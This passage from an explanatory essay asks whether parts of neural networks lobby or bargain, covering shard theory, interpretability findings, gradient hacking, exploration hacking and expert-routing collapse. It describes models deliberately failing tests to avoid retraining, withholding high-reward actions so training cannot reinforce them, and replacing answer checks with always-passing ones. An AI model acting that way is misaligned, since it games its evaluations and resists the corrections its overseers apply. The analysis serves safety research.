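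Ngo also raises objections to all of these assumptions. Researchers dispute whether AI systems understand their own situation, so it is even more speculative to say that their parts do. He finds this plausible for high-level parts, such as whole worldviews, but increasingly implausible for smaller ones. Gradient descent may also change a network's goals regardless of any agreement among them, though he thinks AI systems may eventually find ways to influence their own training.

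His remaining objection is that nothing outside the agent enforces its internal agreements. Keeping an old commitment may come to require large sacrifices, and the earlier version of the agent was usually too limited to predict whether later versions would keep it. Ngo tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its past self's commitments has little reason to expect its future self to honour its own. But this is a reason for the agent as a whole. A subagent that breaks a deal keeps the gain, while all the subagents share the loss of trust, so it may have the same reason to cheat as a division has to lobby.

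Ngo acknowledges that even when the coalition holds together, letting many subagents weigh in on every decision breaks down the boundaries between them, a process that the economist Robin Hanson has described in organizations. Reorganizing the subagents from time to time might help, but they would have little reason to trust a reorganization imposed from above. One reader thought the real damage came from subagents competing to get round the boundaries. These harms would be influence costs if they occurred, but Ngo calls the whole picture speculative and vague.

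### Competing, bargaining and lobbying

Political words such as "bid" and "coalition" can refer to competition by activation strength, to bargaining or to an influence activity, and each needs different evidence. Suppose a friend phones the man with the running shoes on a Tuesday, when his friendship shard still has a strength of 6.

If activation strength determines his choice, he goes to the pub, because 5.4 is greater than 4. His choices should change when something strengthens or weakens either shard's activation, and neither shard has to represent the other.

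If the shards have struck a bargain to run on Tuesdays and go to the pub on Fridays, he might run on a Tuesday even when the pub has the stronger pull. That would not prove there is a bargain, since he may just be in the habit of running on Tuesdays. A better test is whether he still runs on Tuesdays after the pub starts closing on Fridays. A habit would continue for a while, but a bargain would lapse, because the friendship shard gave up Tuesdays only in return for Fridays.

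Ngo describes another possible sign of bargaining. A subagent that shared human goals might gain influence over an AI because it could warn people about the other subagents, even if it never did. Influence from an unused threat would be hard to explain by activation strength alone.

An influence activity requires a component that misleads or bypasses the decision process. For example, the man might wrongly remember that he ran yesterday, which lowers the fitness shard's activation, so he goes to the pub. If the memory were corrected, he would go running. One such mistake would be weak evidence of an influence activity, but a researcher might find that these mistakes usually favour the pub and persist because they favour it.

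Shard theory suggests how internal lobbying could arise without a plan. Reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, so if thinking "I ran yesterday" helped someone skip a run and have a good evening, that excuse becomes more likely to come to mind again.

| Process | What he does on Tuesday | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| **Activation strength** | Goes to the pub, because that pull is stronger | Changing the strength of either pull changes his choices |
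| **Bargaining** | Runs, because the pub gets Fridays | He stops giving up Tuesdays once Fridays are gone |
| **Influence activity** | Goes to the pub, believing he ran yesterday | Correcting the belief sends him running, and such errors persist because they favour the pub |

### Cheese or corner

Turner supervised an early search for competing goals inside an artificial network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that another team had trained to solve mazes, with a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right, so heading for the cheese and heading for the corner usually led to the same reward.

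The researchers then put the cheese anywhere in the maze. The network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They analysed about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square. Always guessing that the network would go to the cheese was right 71.4 percent of the time. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4 percent of the time, with a little over a third fewer errors.

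One of these distances was the straight line from the fork to the cheese. It helped predict the choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps, although a straight line through walls is a poor measure of the length of the journey. They concluded that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it, much as a friend's phone call activates the friendship shard.

Mini and colleagues also examined the network's activity about halfway through. This activity consists of 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers. They identified by eye 11 grids that were active where the cheese lay, then replaced the contents of these grids with activity from a different maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese lay somewhere else in the other maze, compared with 11 percent when it lay in the same place.

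Changing just one of the 32,768 numbers often sent the network toward a different part of the maze. Moving the real cheese worked even better, so the network probably contains other circuits that track the cheese.

Another set of edits tests whether the two goals simply outbid each other. The researchers recorded how the network's activity differed with and without cheese. Subtracting this difference made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar pattern for the corner made the network more likely to go there, but subtracting that pattern did not make it less likely. If each pattern set the size of a bid, adding and subtracting it should both have changed the network's behaviour. Subtracting the cheese pattern often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so the pattern may represent where the cheese is more than how strongly the network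 pursues it.

The study is good evidence that one trained network can pursue different goals in different contexts. But it did not test for bargaining, and the only misleading signals it reports are ones the experimenters put in.

### Neurons with one main job

A researcher has to be able to tell a larger network's parts apart before finding which ones compete. Neurons, the small units that each compute one number, were hard to use as those parts because many of them seemed to respond to unrelated things.

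In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are easier to understand than this suggests. Cammarata considers a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of these had one main function and about 7 percent had two related ones. Some apparent mixtures arise as a neuron's function grows during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself".

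Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on what counts as one job. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, but Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that this figure is not directly comparable to the 90 percent. GPT-2 XL, the model in the 2023 project, allows a closer comparison. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 percent of 500 of its neurons, chosen at random.

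Similarly, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's activity can be described as sparsely using its neurons as using the separate networks that researchers train to untangle it. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in a related Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9 percent. Most of its neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some had mixed roles.

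In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for the AI company Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron adds to a model's output. A single neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled.

Most neurons across 43 areas of the mouse cortex respond to several kinds of information, according to UA.News' *Most neurons in the mouse cortex found to be versatile*, though specialized responses were more common in the areas that process the senses. The versatility of most neurons weakens the argument of Alonso and colleagues, who used specialized visual neurons to support the assumption that brain systems serve only their own tasks.

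Even in a language model, a neuron with one main job does not necessarily belong to one shard. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the name "John" both to an answer about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and to an answer about who wrote the fourth Gospel. That neuron could contribute equally well to an interest in hacking and an interest in scripture. So a shard would probably be a pattern across many neurons, some of which also take part in other shards.

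Reading neurons one at a time could easily miss such a pattern. In Hindustan Times, Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. But readable neurons would make it easier to test for influence activities. A researcher could check whether the neurons that favour an action also change the information the model uses to choose.

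### Traits inside language models

In the coding test, OpenAI's o3 had to break a promise or leave its work unfinished, which set two learned tendencies against each other. The test showed which one prevailed but not how. Experiments on single neurons come closer to showing the mechanism.

*Neuron Persona Library* reports an experiment that pushed each of a model's 442,368 neurons by itself, once up and once down, and asked the model who it was each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 3.9 percent, the model claimed to be something other than an AI. Many other characters are therefore only a small change away. But the push came from outside the model, so the result does not show that these characters compete for control in ordinary use.

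Shone and Dunlap (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, 2026) compared models before and after further training gave them new behaviours. Some of the models showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more widely. The further training reused functions that neurons already had. A new trait of this kind is more like a new assignment for a firm's existing staff than a new division with its own staff.

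They also tested methods for making a model unlearn hazardous knowledge and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A component can therefore lose its influence on behaviour and still remain in the network. The component need not have done anything to protect itself, since blocking knowledge may be easier than erasing it.

### One strategist at a time

Goals can compete for control of behaviour without scheming against one another. Some critics of the subagent picture, including one who spent decades in computational neuroscience, argue that the human brain can do only one piece of strategic thinking at a time. Planning several steps ahead relies on the global workspace, a group of tightly connected higher brain areas. Goals compete for this workspace in parallel, but through fairly simple learned associations. A writer who dreads criticism might tidy her desk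 instead of opening her editor's email, even if no part of her planned to, because putting off such emails has brought relief before.

On this view, a person is one agent who pursues different goals in turn, and she can apply her full ability to plan only to the goal she is pursuing at the time. The critics say that the neuroscientific evidence consistently supports this view, though all of it is indirect. If they are right, Ngo's account of subagents that understand their situation and bargain with one another describes people poorly.

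Their opponents point out that people often deceive themselves, especially about status. A goal can also distort a person's thinking while it controls their behaviour. Suppose a woman who is saving for a house sees an expensive coat and buys it quickly, before she can think about her bank balance, which would have changed her mind. She ignored the balance herself while she wanted the coat, without any hidden part of her plotting.

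The critics can explain this by association too. Thinking about the balance has spoiled purchases before, so she has learned to avoid the thought. One way to test the two explanations is to tell her that her balance has just gone up a lot. If she was avoiding the figure as part of a plan to get the coat, she should now be happy to check it, whereas a learned aversion would fade more slowly.

Either way, she decides without the relevant information and may regret the coat. The serial view therefore counts against the idea that parts plot, but not against influence activities that reward has built up into habits.

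Language models may have something like a workspace too. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that a model can report on a privileged set of its internal representations and use them in flexible reasoning, while a much larger volume of processing happens automatically. Their method identifies concepts that the model is ready to put into words, even if they never appear in its output. If complicated planning has to pass through this workspace, researchers can look there for a component that schemes, but a habit that distorts decisions through automatic processing could be much harder to find.

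## Can a component steer or block its own training updates?

Influence over training could last much longer than influence over a single decision, because training determines which components stay in a network and how strongly each one affects its behaviour.

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described this possibility in a 2019 essay, *Gradient hacking*. His definition covers only a network that has learned to pursue a goal of its own and behaves well in training just to protect that goal. Such a network hacks its gradients if it deliberately acts so that gradient descent updates it in a particular way.

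### A division or the whole firm

People use the term for two different conflicts. In one, a subnetwork works against the rest of its network, as a division lobbies at the expense of its firm. In the other, a whole model works against the people training it, more like a firm misleading its regulator, and the model's parts may be cooperating with each other.

Suppose a model deliberately fails an arithmetic test because it expects its trainers to retrain it if it passes. The circuits that do the arithmetic and those that choose the wrong answer serve the same plan. This is a serious problem for the trainers, but the model has no internal influence cost, because no part gains at the expense of the whole.

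A whole model also has far more information than a subnetwork, which has only the signals that reach it. The model may have learned about gradient descent from its training data and be able to infer that it is in training. We can therefore infer little from evidence that models can resist training about whether their parts can.

Richard Ngo proposed a broader definition in a 2022 essay also titled *Gradient hacking*. Under it, a model has information about its possible training paths that the training algorithm does not take into account, and uses that information to influence which path it takes. The effect need not be permanent and may only have to last until the programmers deploy the model.

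Ngo doubts that this is a natural category, since a person who tries to make her goals more coherent also changes what she will want later. One reader of Hubinger's essay wanted to drop the requirement that the component have a goal, and to include patterns that spread through a network like a cancer. The broader definition is better for studying influence costs, because the network loses just as much when the component has no goal.

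### Failing on purpose when altered

Hubinger's original example was a model that checks whether its goal still meets some criterion and fails badly if the goal does not. Any change to the goal would then raise the loss, so gradient descent would supposedly not change it.

*Extremely naive gradient hacking doesn't work* (2022) explains the flaw in this example. If the loss is smooth and a tiny increase in a parameter makes it worse, then a tiny decrease makes it better by the same amount. A model therefore can't make the loss slope upward in both directions. It can make itself fail after a larger change, but that doesn't affect the slope at its current parameters. Hubinger told the essay's writer in November 2022 that he no longer endorsed the example.

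A small calculation shows what happens next. Suppose a parameter *θ* encodes a component's goal, and the component needs *θ* to stay at 2. The task would go better with a lower value, so the task loss is 0.5*θ*. The component adds a penalty of strength *k* whenever *θ* moves:

L = 0.5θ + k(θ − 2)².

At *θ* = 2, the penalty and its slope are both zero. The total slope is therefore 0.5, the same as without the penalty, so gradient descent lowers *θ*.

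Once *θ* has moved, the penalty pushes it back toward 2. With *k* = 1, the two slopes cancel at *θ* = 1.75, so if *k* were fixed, the component would keep most of its goal. But *k* is also a parameter, and the slope of the loss with respect to *k* is (*θ* − 2)², which is positive whenever *θ* differs from 2, so training lowers *k*.

| Strength of penalty, *k* | Where *θ* settles | Slope for *k* |
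|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1.75 | 0.0625 |
| **0.5** | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| **0.25** | 1 | 1 |

Each time *k* halves, *θ* settles twice as far from 2 and the pressure on *k* quadruples, so the penalty weakens slowly at first and then quickly.

A reader of Hubinger's essay pointed out that a penalty that starts suddenly works no better. An ordinary training step will eventually trigger it, and training will then weaken the mechanism, as it weakened the saboteur's threat.

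### Why nobody could build one by hand

Leo Gao's *Obstacles to gradient hacking* summarizes a long online discussion in which researchers tried to construct an example of gradient hacking. They imagined a network with one subnetwork that does the task and a second that has a different objective. Another part of the network spoils the first subnetwork's output unless the second does well at its own objective. If this worked, training could lower the loss by making the second subnetwork better at that objective.

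The enforcing part has to meet two requirements that generally conflict. Training must not change it, or it will erode as *k* did. But slopes have to pass through it, because the second subnetwork affects the loss only through the enforcing part and would otherwise learn nothing. In an ordinary network, a part that passes slopes back to earlier parts will generally receive slopes for its own parameters too. Multiplying a part's output by zero would protect it from training, but would also stop it from affecting anything.

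Gao considers whether another component might keep the enforcing part in place because the part is useful to it. This seems unstable, since the other component would adjust the part to suit its own function. A quirk that designers built into the network might meet both demands, but the component's protection would then come from the designers.

Redundancy looked more promising because if two copies of a mechanism do the same job, changing either one alone may make no difference, so both might escape training. A short proof in the discussion rules out the simplest version. Suppose the copies produce the values *f₁* and *f₂*, and a smooth function C(*f₁*, *f₂*) combines them. If neither copy is to receive an update while they agree, the slope of C with respect to each value must be zero wherever *f₁* = *f₂*. When both values change together at the same rate, the slope of C is the sum of these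 two slopes, which is also zero. C therefore has the same value whatever the copies agree on, so it passes no information about the agreed value to the rest of the network.

The person who had suggested redundancy replied that his scheme did not need a single combining step, and the proof doesn't cover schemes without one. Gao reports that the group found neither a good example nor a proof that none exists.

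One reader of Hubinger's essay had tried a simpler experiment. He trained a network to read handwritten digits but always mistake one particular digit for another, while also making the gradients on the misread digits zero. He hoped this would stop further training from correcting the mistake. Further training did correct it, though he says he did not try very hard to prevent this.

Gao's follow-up, *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* (2021), suggests that these failures had a common cause. In ordinary training, the "loss landscape", meaning the loss for every possible setting of the parameters, is fixed before training begins. A gradient hacker therefore can't reshape it, though people often describe gradient hacking that way. A component can shape only a slice of the landscape, which shows how the loss varies with the other parameters while the component's own are held constant. Training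 changes the component's parameters too, so the slice keeps changing, usually in whatever direction makes the conditions set by the component easier to meet.

That leaves three possibilities. The network may settle at a point where no small change lowers the loss and the component happens to do well. Some imperfection may keep training from settling. Or the loss may change as the network learns, as happens in reinforcement learning.

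As an example of the first, Gao imagines a network with two resting points. At one, it always answers correctly and has a loss of 0. At the other, it does something extremely dangerous 1 percent of the time and has a loss of 0.1. Gao suspects that large networks rarely get stuck anywhere so bad, though the argument is informal. Even if one did, a researcher would still have to show that a component had steered it there, since a network could get stuck without such steering, just as the two team members were stuck with method Y though neither had lobbied for it.

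### Success with outside protection

A component can steer or block its own training updates if something else shields it. *A toy model of gradient hacking* considers a mixture of a good model and a bad one, where training adjusts only each model's share. The good model has a loss of 0. The bad model can detect its share and performs worse as the good model's share rises. The table gives invented figures for such a case, where the mixture's loss is the average of the two models' losses, weighted by their shares.

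| Good model's share | Bad model's loss | Mixture's loss |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 1 | 1 |
| **50%** | 3 | 1.5 |
| **90%** | 19 | 1.9 |

From any of these mixtures, gradient descent lowers the loss by giving the bad model more weight. Giving the good model all the weight would bring the loss to 0, but no series of small improvements leads there. This is close to lobbying as Milgrom and Roberts describe it, because one part gains resources by affecting the information used to allocate them.

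Training never changes the bad model's parameters. If it did, it would also reduce the losses of 3 and 19 directly, and the strategy would gradually weaken. The writer conceded to a sceptical reader that it was hard to think of a real task where the losses combine this way, and did not explain how the bad model could arise or learn its share.

The best-known experiment on resistance to training also used outside protection. Pope (2021), in *Meta learning to gradient hack*, searched for starting parameters that would make a small four-layer network hard to retrain. The network was meant to output a constant 1 even after gradient descent had trained it towards producing a sine wave.

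Pope found these parameters by meta-learning, which here means using one training process to prepare a network for another. In each of 100,000 cycles, the inner process trained the network on the sine wave for 70 to 120 steps. The outer process then measured how far the network's output was from a constant 1, calculated how each starting parameter had affected that distance through all the inner training steps, and adjusted the starting parameters to reduce it.

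The output of a network with random starting parameters began to bend toward the sine wave within 10 steps. The prepared network's output was still flat after 70 steps. It stayed flat when Pope trained the network for 10,000 steps with a learning rate 10,000 times higher.

The output's height did change, from about 1.68 to about 1, because the bias, the last number the network adds to its output, could still be trained. Pope used the average absolute error as the loss, so as long as the output was above the whole sine wave, the slope of the loss with respect to the bias was exactly 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, 70 steps lower the output by 0.7, from 1.68 to 0.98. The outer process had apparently started the output too high so that training would bring it down to the right height.

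Pope first thought that some enormous parameters made the network resist retraining, then found that they were incidental. The units feeding the final layer had all shut off, so the network could produce only a constant, whatever the input. Gradients couldn't pass back through those units either, which made the network very hard to retrain. Gao, who had guessed the mechanism, pointed out that a part protected in this way can't do anything useful during training.

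The experiment shows that some parameter settings can defeat gradient descent, but it does not show a component defending itself. The protection came from the outer process, which could repeat the inner training 100,000 times and trace every effect back to the start, something no subnetwork can do.

Developers have tried something similar on a larger scale by training their models to resist tampering. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* uses their experience to argue that gradient hacking would be hard under supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on fixed examples with correct answers. One leading method optimizes a model's parameters directly for resistance, with full control of the data and the training algorithm, but several hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undo that resistance. A gradient-hacking component would have fewer options than these developers. The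 inference is reasonable, but it depends on current methods, which may improve.

### Slack in real training

The argument against gradient hacking relies on five properties of ideal gradient descent, but practical training departs from this ideal. Conjecture lists four departures that might let a harmful component influence its own training updates.

| Departure | Why it might matter | Whether researchers can observe it |
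|---|---|---|
| **Clipping, which caps the size of an update** | A component may change much more slowly than its effect on the loss would require | Yes, by recording which updates reach the cap |
| **Averaging over a small batch of examples** | Opposite effects on different examples can cancel | With difficulty |
| **Badly conditioned regions, where the loss is very flat in some directions and steep in others** | A component may change too little before training ends | Yes, by measuring the curvature of the loss |
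| **Steps without a usable slope, such as rounding** | Information about a component's effect may not reach it | Yes, mostly from the network's design |

Clipping and flat regions mainly delay a component's removal. If the slope for a component is a thousand times smaller than usual, training may need about a thousand times as many steps to remove it. An endless training run would eventually do so, but companies usually stop training large models well before the loss has settled, because more steps would be a poor use of computing power. Conjecture points out that better algorithms leave less of this training undone, so improvements that make training cheaper may also make it harder for a harmful component to last.

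Batch averaging is the hardest to judge. Suppose the slope for a parameter is +3 on one example and −3 on another. If both are in the same batch, the average is zero and the parameter does not change. This is not always a fault, because if the slopes also cancel over the whole dataset, a small change to the parameter would not affect the average loss, and even ideal gradient descent would leave the parameter unchanged.

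Batching itself would help a component only if the slopes kept cancelling within small random samples. But programmers usually shuffle the examples, so sooner or later two examples with a slope of +3 will land in the same batch with nothing to offset them. To depend on favourable combinations, a component would need some influence over which examples appeared together, and in ordinary training it has none.

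Cancellation is also common without any hacking. *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (2023) tracked groups of unusual images while training an image classifier in batches of 128. The groups came in pairs, and when the loss on one group rose, the loss on its partner often fell, though the losses did not alternate at every step. Opposing slopes around a suspicious component would therefore be quite normal.

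Researchers can use these features to decide where to look for gradient hackers and to identify where a proof based on ideal gradient descent stops applying. None of the features is evidence that gradient hackers exist.

### When the network chooses its own lessons

In ordinary supervised training, the network's answer to one example does not affect which example comes next. In reinforcement learning it can, which is why Conjecture exempts this case from its argument, and this is the exception that matters most for components.

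A delivery robot can use either of two corridors. The left one earns a reward of 10 per trip and the right one earns 6. One component exaggerates the danger on the left, so the robot's estimate for that corridor is only 4. The robot therefore always goes right, earns 4 less per trip than it could, and never gets the data that would correct the estimate. A fixed set of training examples would have included trips through both corridors, and gradient descent would have corrected the component.

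Like the fear of flying, the component needs neither a goal nor knowledge of training, so Ngo's definition excludes it. But it survives because of its effect on the robot's choices, and the robot is worse off, which is very nearly an influence cost. Engineers would call this a failure of exploration, and they usually fix it by having the robot sometimes choose at random. If the robot goes left on 5 percent of its trips, it gets the evidence it was missing.

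A whole model might deliberately steer or block its own training updates. In Ngo's example, a model can identify which actions would earn a high reward but doesn't take them, so training never reinforces them. GRPO, a training method, compares several answers to the same question and credits each one according to how its reward differs from the group's average. If the model gets every answer wrong, all the rewards equal that average and every answer receives zero credit.

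Many researchers, including Ngo, now call this exploration hacking and reserve "gradient hacking" for interference with gradient descent itself. Jang, Falck and colleagues found in *Exploration Hacking* (2026) that some models can resist reinforcement learning, but that supervised fine-tuning quickly recovers the abilities they suppress. They studied whole models, so their results do not show that one part of a model resisted training at the expense of another.

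The loop can also be much slower. Gao gives the example of a language model that writes funny lines, which people repost and which end up in the data for further training. The model then becomes more likely to write such lines. Something in the model has influenced its own training, but this hardly counts as lobbying, since the lines spread because people enjoy them.

### An experiment on one component

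Components can affect what other components learn. The saboteur in the toy network persisted because another part compensated for it, and researchers have used a related effect on purpose. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on number puzzles where it could also earn the reward by cheating, for example by replacing the test of its answer with one that always passes. A monitor could detect this trick but not the others.

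The researchers gave the model two extra sets of neurons. Attempts that the monitor flagged updated only one of the sets, while other attempts updated both. After training, the researchers deleted the set that had learned from the flagged attempts. Before the deletion, the model used the detectable trick on up to 38 percent of attempts. Afterwards, it hardly cheated, and it had not taken up the undetectable tricks. When both sets learned from every attempt, deleting one still left a cheating rate of roughly 22 percent.

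One likely reason is that a model that already cheats in one way gains less from learning another. Once one set of neurons makes cheating likely, the other set may also receive smaller updates towards cheating, but Ward and colleagues consider their evidence for this limited. Either way, one component's behaviour can change another's training. In this case, the component did not do so for its own benefit, and the researchers decided which set received which updates.

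Other proposals for testing gradient hacking would not settle whether a component can do it. Joe Carlsmith suggests in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that researchers could treat gradient hacking as a capability like any other and test whether a model can alter its own or another model's parameters to produce a chosen result after training. That would measure what a whole model can do when told to try.

Larsen and Kwa (2023), in *Challenge*, pose a mathematical problem that comes closer. They ask for a network that contains activity equal to its own gradient and that returns to a certain parameter setting after any small disturbance, even though a better setting exists. Readers proposed a network with every parameter at zero, but it would not generally return to zero after a disturbance. Another proposal was a layer that calculates the gradient without affecting the output. That fails because nothing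 in training would restore the layer's parameters after a disturbance. Even a solution would not necessarily show a network steering its own training, since the definition does not require the calculated gradient to cause the network's return.

A more decisive experiment would start with a harmful component that arose in ordinary training. Researchers would first confirm that the network could reach a lower loss without it once the other parts had readjusted, to rule out components that survive because they are useful. They would then train two copies of the network on the same examples in the same order. One copy would train normally, while in the other they would replace the signals by which the component seemed to protect itself with neutral ones. If the component lasted in the first copy but faded in the second, and the same treatment had no comparable effect on ordinary components, the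 harmful component's own behaviour would be protecting it from training.

Reinforcement learning needs a further comparison, in which one copy learns from its own attempts and the other learns from attempts researchers collected with the component switched off. If the component survived only in the first copy, it would be steering its training by influencing the data, as the robot's exaggerated fear does.

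None of the work described here makes either comparison on a component that arose by itself. The failed constructions and the mathematics suggest that self-protection is very difficult under supervised training, especially for a component that affects the loss on many examples. Reinforcement learning allows a plausible and quite simple route to self-protection, but nobody in this literature has shown a component of a large network using it.

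## Does one loss give every component accurate credit?

A component that cannot steer its own training may still receive credit it did not earn. The argument that a shared loss leaves components nothing to lobby for relies on the assumption that training strengthens each one only for what it contributes. That depends on how credit is divided and on whether every component gets enough practice for its contribution to show.

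### An idle component under two rules

Suppose a system earns a reward of 1 on half its attempts and 0 on the rest. One component performs the task and is active on every attempt. A second component is active on a random half of the attempts and has no effect on the outcome.

One rule, which Holland's scheme used, splits each reward equally among the components active when it arrives. On a quarter of all attempts, a reward arrives while the idle component is active. That component gets half of the reward, so it receives ¼ × ½ = 0.125 per attempt on average. The working component receives 0.375, so a quarter of the credit goes to the idle component.

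The other rule is the policy gradient, which underlies GRPO and many other methods of training on rewards. Let *a* be 1 when the idle component fires and 0 when it is silent, *p* the probability that it fires, and *R* the reward. If a single parameter sets *p* through the usual S-shaped curve, the update to that parameter after each attempt is the learning rate times

R × (a − p).

With *p* at one-half, the possible values are:

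| | System succeeds | System fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Component fires** | +0.5 | 0 |
| **Component is silent** | −0.5 | 0 |

All four cases are equally likely, so the average update is zero. The same reasoning covers components that do have an effect. Let *q₁* be the system's success rate when the component fires and *q₀* its success rate when the component is silent. Firing happens with probability *p* and adds *q₁*(1 − *p*) on average. Silence happens with probability 1 − *p* and subtracts *q₀p*. The average update is therefore

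p × q₁(1 − p) − (1 − p) × q₀p = p(1 − p)(q₁ − q₀).

This is zero whenever firing is independent of success, positive when firing helps and negative when it hurts.

Suppose the component's firing now lowers the success rate from 50 to 40 percent. Equal sharing still credits it with ½ × 0.4 × ½ = 0.1 per attempt, but the policy gradient gives it an average update of ¼ × (−0.1) = −0.025, so training weakens it.

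But individual updates are about ±0.5, some twenty times larger than that average, so the system needs about 700 attempts before the accumulated push against the component is twice as large as the typical random drift. Subtracting the long-run average reward first, a step similar to GRPO's, leaves the average update unchanged and cuts the attempts needed to about 400. Luck alone also moves a harmless idle component. With a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred attempts would typically move its firing rate from 50 percent to about 59 or 41 percent.

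One reward can give every component accurate credit on average, even though they all receive the same number, but only if each component gets tried and trains on the reward itself. Many real systems fail to meet one of these requirements.

### Experts that get practice because they had practice

In a mixture-of-experts model, only the experts that the router picks for a token learn from it. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) reports that the router tended to settle on the same few experts. The experts it favoured early trained faster, so it chose them even more.

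For example, expert A might start with a loss of 3 on legal text and expert B with a loss of 3.1. With training on legal text, A's loss would fall to 2 and B's to 1. If the router sends all the legal text to A, A's loss falls to 2 while B's stays at 3.1. The router picks the better expert at every step, but the network's loss on legal text ends up 1 higher than if B had been trained on it instead.

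Shazeer and colleagues measured the damage in a model with 256 experts, four of which processed each token. They trained it with and without two extra loss terms that push the router to spread the work across the experts, then compared perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Weight on each balancing term | Perplexity | Busiest expert's load, relative to the average |
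|---|---|---|
| **0** | 39.8 | 17.8 |
| **0.01** | 35.7 | 1.37 |
| **0.1** | 35.6 | 1.14 |
| **1** | 35.7 | 1.07 |

A balanced model with only 32 experts scored 39.7 in the same series of experiments, so without balancing, the larger model got almost nothing from its other 224 experts. The balanced versions all scored within 0.1 of each other, so the gap of 4 is unlikely to be luck. The problem persists in newer models. *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (2026) describes a few experts receiving most of the tokens while many stay almost idle.

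An expert has almost no means of lobbying the router. In the standard design described in *Three Phases of Expert Routing* (2026), the router's score for an expert depends on the token and the router's own parameters, not on anything the expert computes. An expert in an earlier layer does change the input to later routers, so it could in principle influence them. The paper models the tokens as the players and the experts as the options they choose among, like drivers choosing among roads that get worse with traffic.

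Routing collapse therefore results from competition between experts combined with missing credit. The gradient measures how well the chosen experts did, but not how good the others could have become.

### What it costs to spread the work

The usual remedy today adds a balancing term to the loss:

L = task loss + αN Σ fᵢPᵢ,

where *N* is the number of experts, *fᵢ* is the fraction of tokens that go to expert *i*, *Pᵢ* is the average probability the router gives it, and *α* sets the strength. If four experts share the work evenly, *N* Σ *fᵢPᵢ* is 1. If one takes 70 percent and the others 10 percent each, it is 2.08. Training lowers the term by reducing the router's probabilities for crowded experts.

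With a balancing term added to the task loss, the network no longer has a single loss. When the best expert for a token is crowded, the task loss pushes the token towards that expert and the balancing term pushes it away.

The balancing term is also an imperfect score. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) points out that balanced routing does not minimize it. Suppose there are two experts, A and B, and four tokens. The router gives A a probability of 0.51 on three tokens, so A gets all three, and gives B a probability of 1 on the fourth. A processes three-quarters of the tokens, yet the sum comes to about 0.88, lower than the 1 for an even split.

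Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, removed load balancing from the loss. Their method adds a separate bias to each expert's score when the router picks experts. After every batch, it lowers the bias of each overloaded expert by a small fixed amount and raises the bias of each underused one. The bias affects which experts the router picks but not how much weight their outputs get, and it sends no gradients through the network.

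| Model size | Balancing method | Perplexity | Busiest expert's load above an even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 billion parameters** | Extra loss term | 9.56 | 72% |
| **1 billion parameters** | Bias | 9.50 | 4% |
| **3 billion parameters** | Extra loss term | 7.97 | 52% |
| **3 billion parameters** | Bias | 7.92 | 4% |

The loss term made perplexity about 0.6 percent worse than the bias did, in both model sizes. That difference is small next to the 12 percent that Shazeer and colleagues lost by not balancing at all, though the models are too different for a close comparison. It also doesn't measure the full harm of balancing, because the bias can send a token to its second-best expert too, and Wang and colleagues didn't compare either method with ideal routing.

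DeepSeek adopted the method for its V3 model, according to *Binary-Integer-Programming Based Algorithm for Expert Load Balancing in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2025), and it has become a popular replacement for the loss term. *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (2026) compares how well the two preserve specialization, measured by how much an expert's selection reveals about which of seven domains a text came from. Each increase in the strength of the loss term made the load more even but reduced specialization. Even at its highest setting, the loss term left the load less balanced than either of two bias methods and preserved less specialization.

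In *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026), penalizing uneven use of the experts sometimes made training less likely to recover the true experts within the available steps, even in cases where the true experts contributed equally. Perhaps experts need to be used unequally for a while before they can specialize.

Experts are balanced partly to keep the hardware efficient. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) separates this goal from preventing collapse, since experts often run on different chips and everything waits for the slowest. An even load may therefore suit the hardware even when the model would perform better with an uneven one. The small losses from balancing come from giving neglected experts practice and keeping the hardware fast. They would count as influence costs only if the balancing rule existed to stop experts from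 lobbying.

### An actor and its critic

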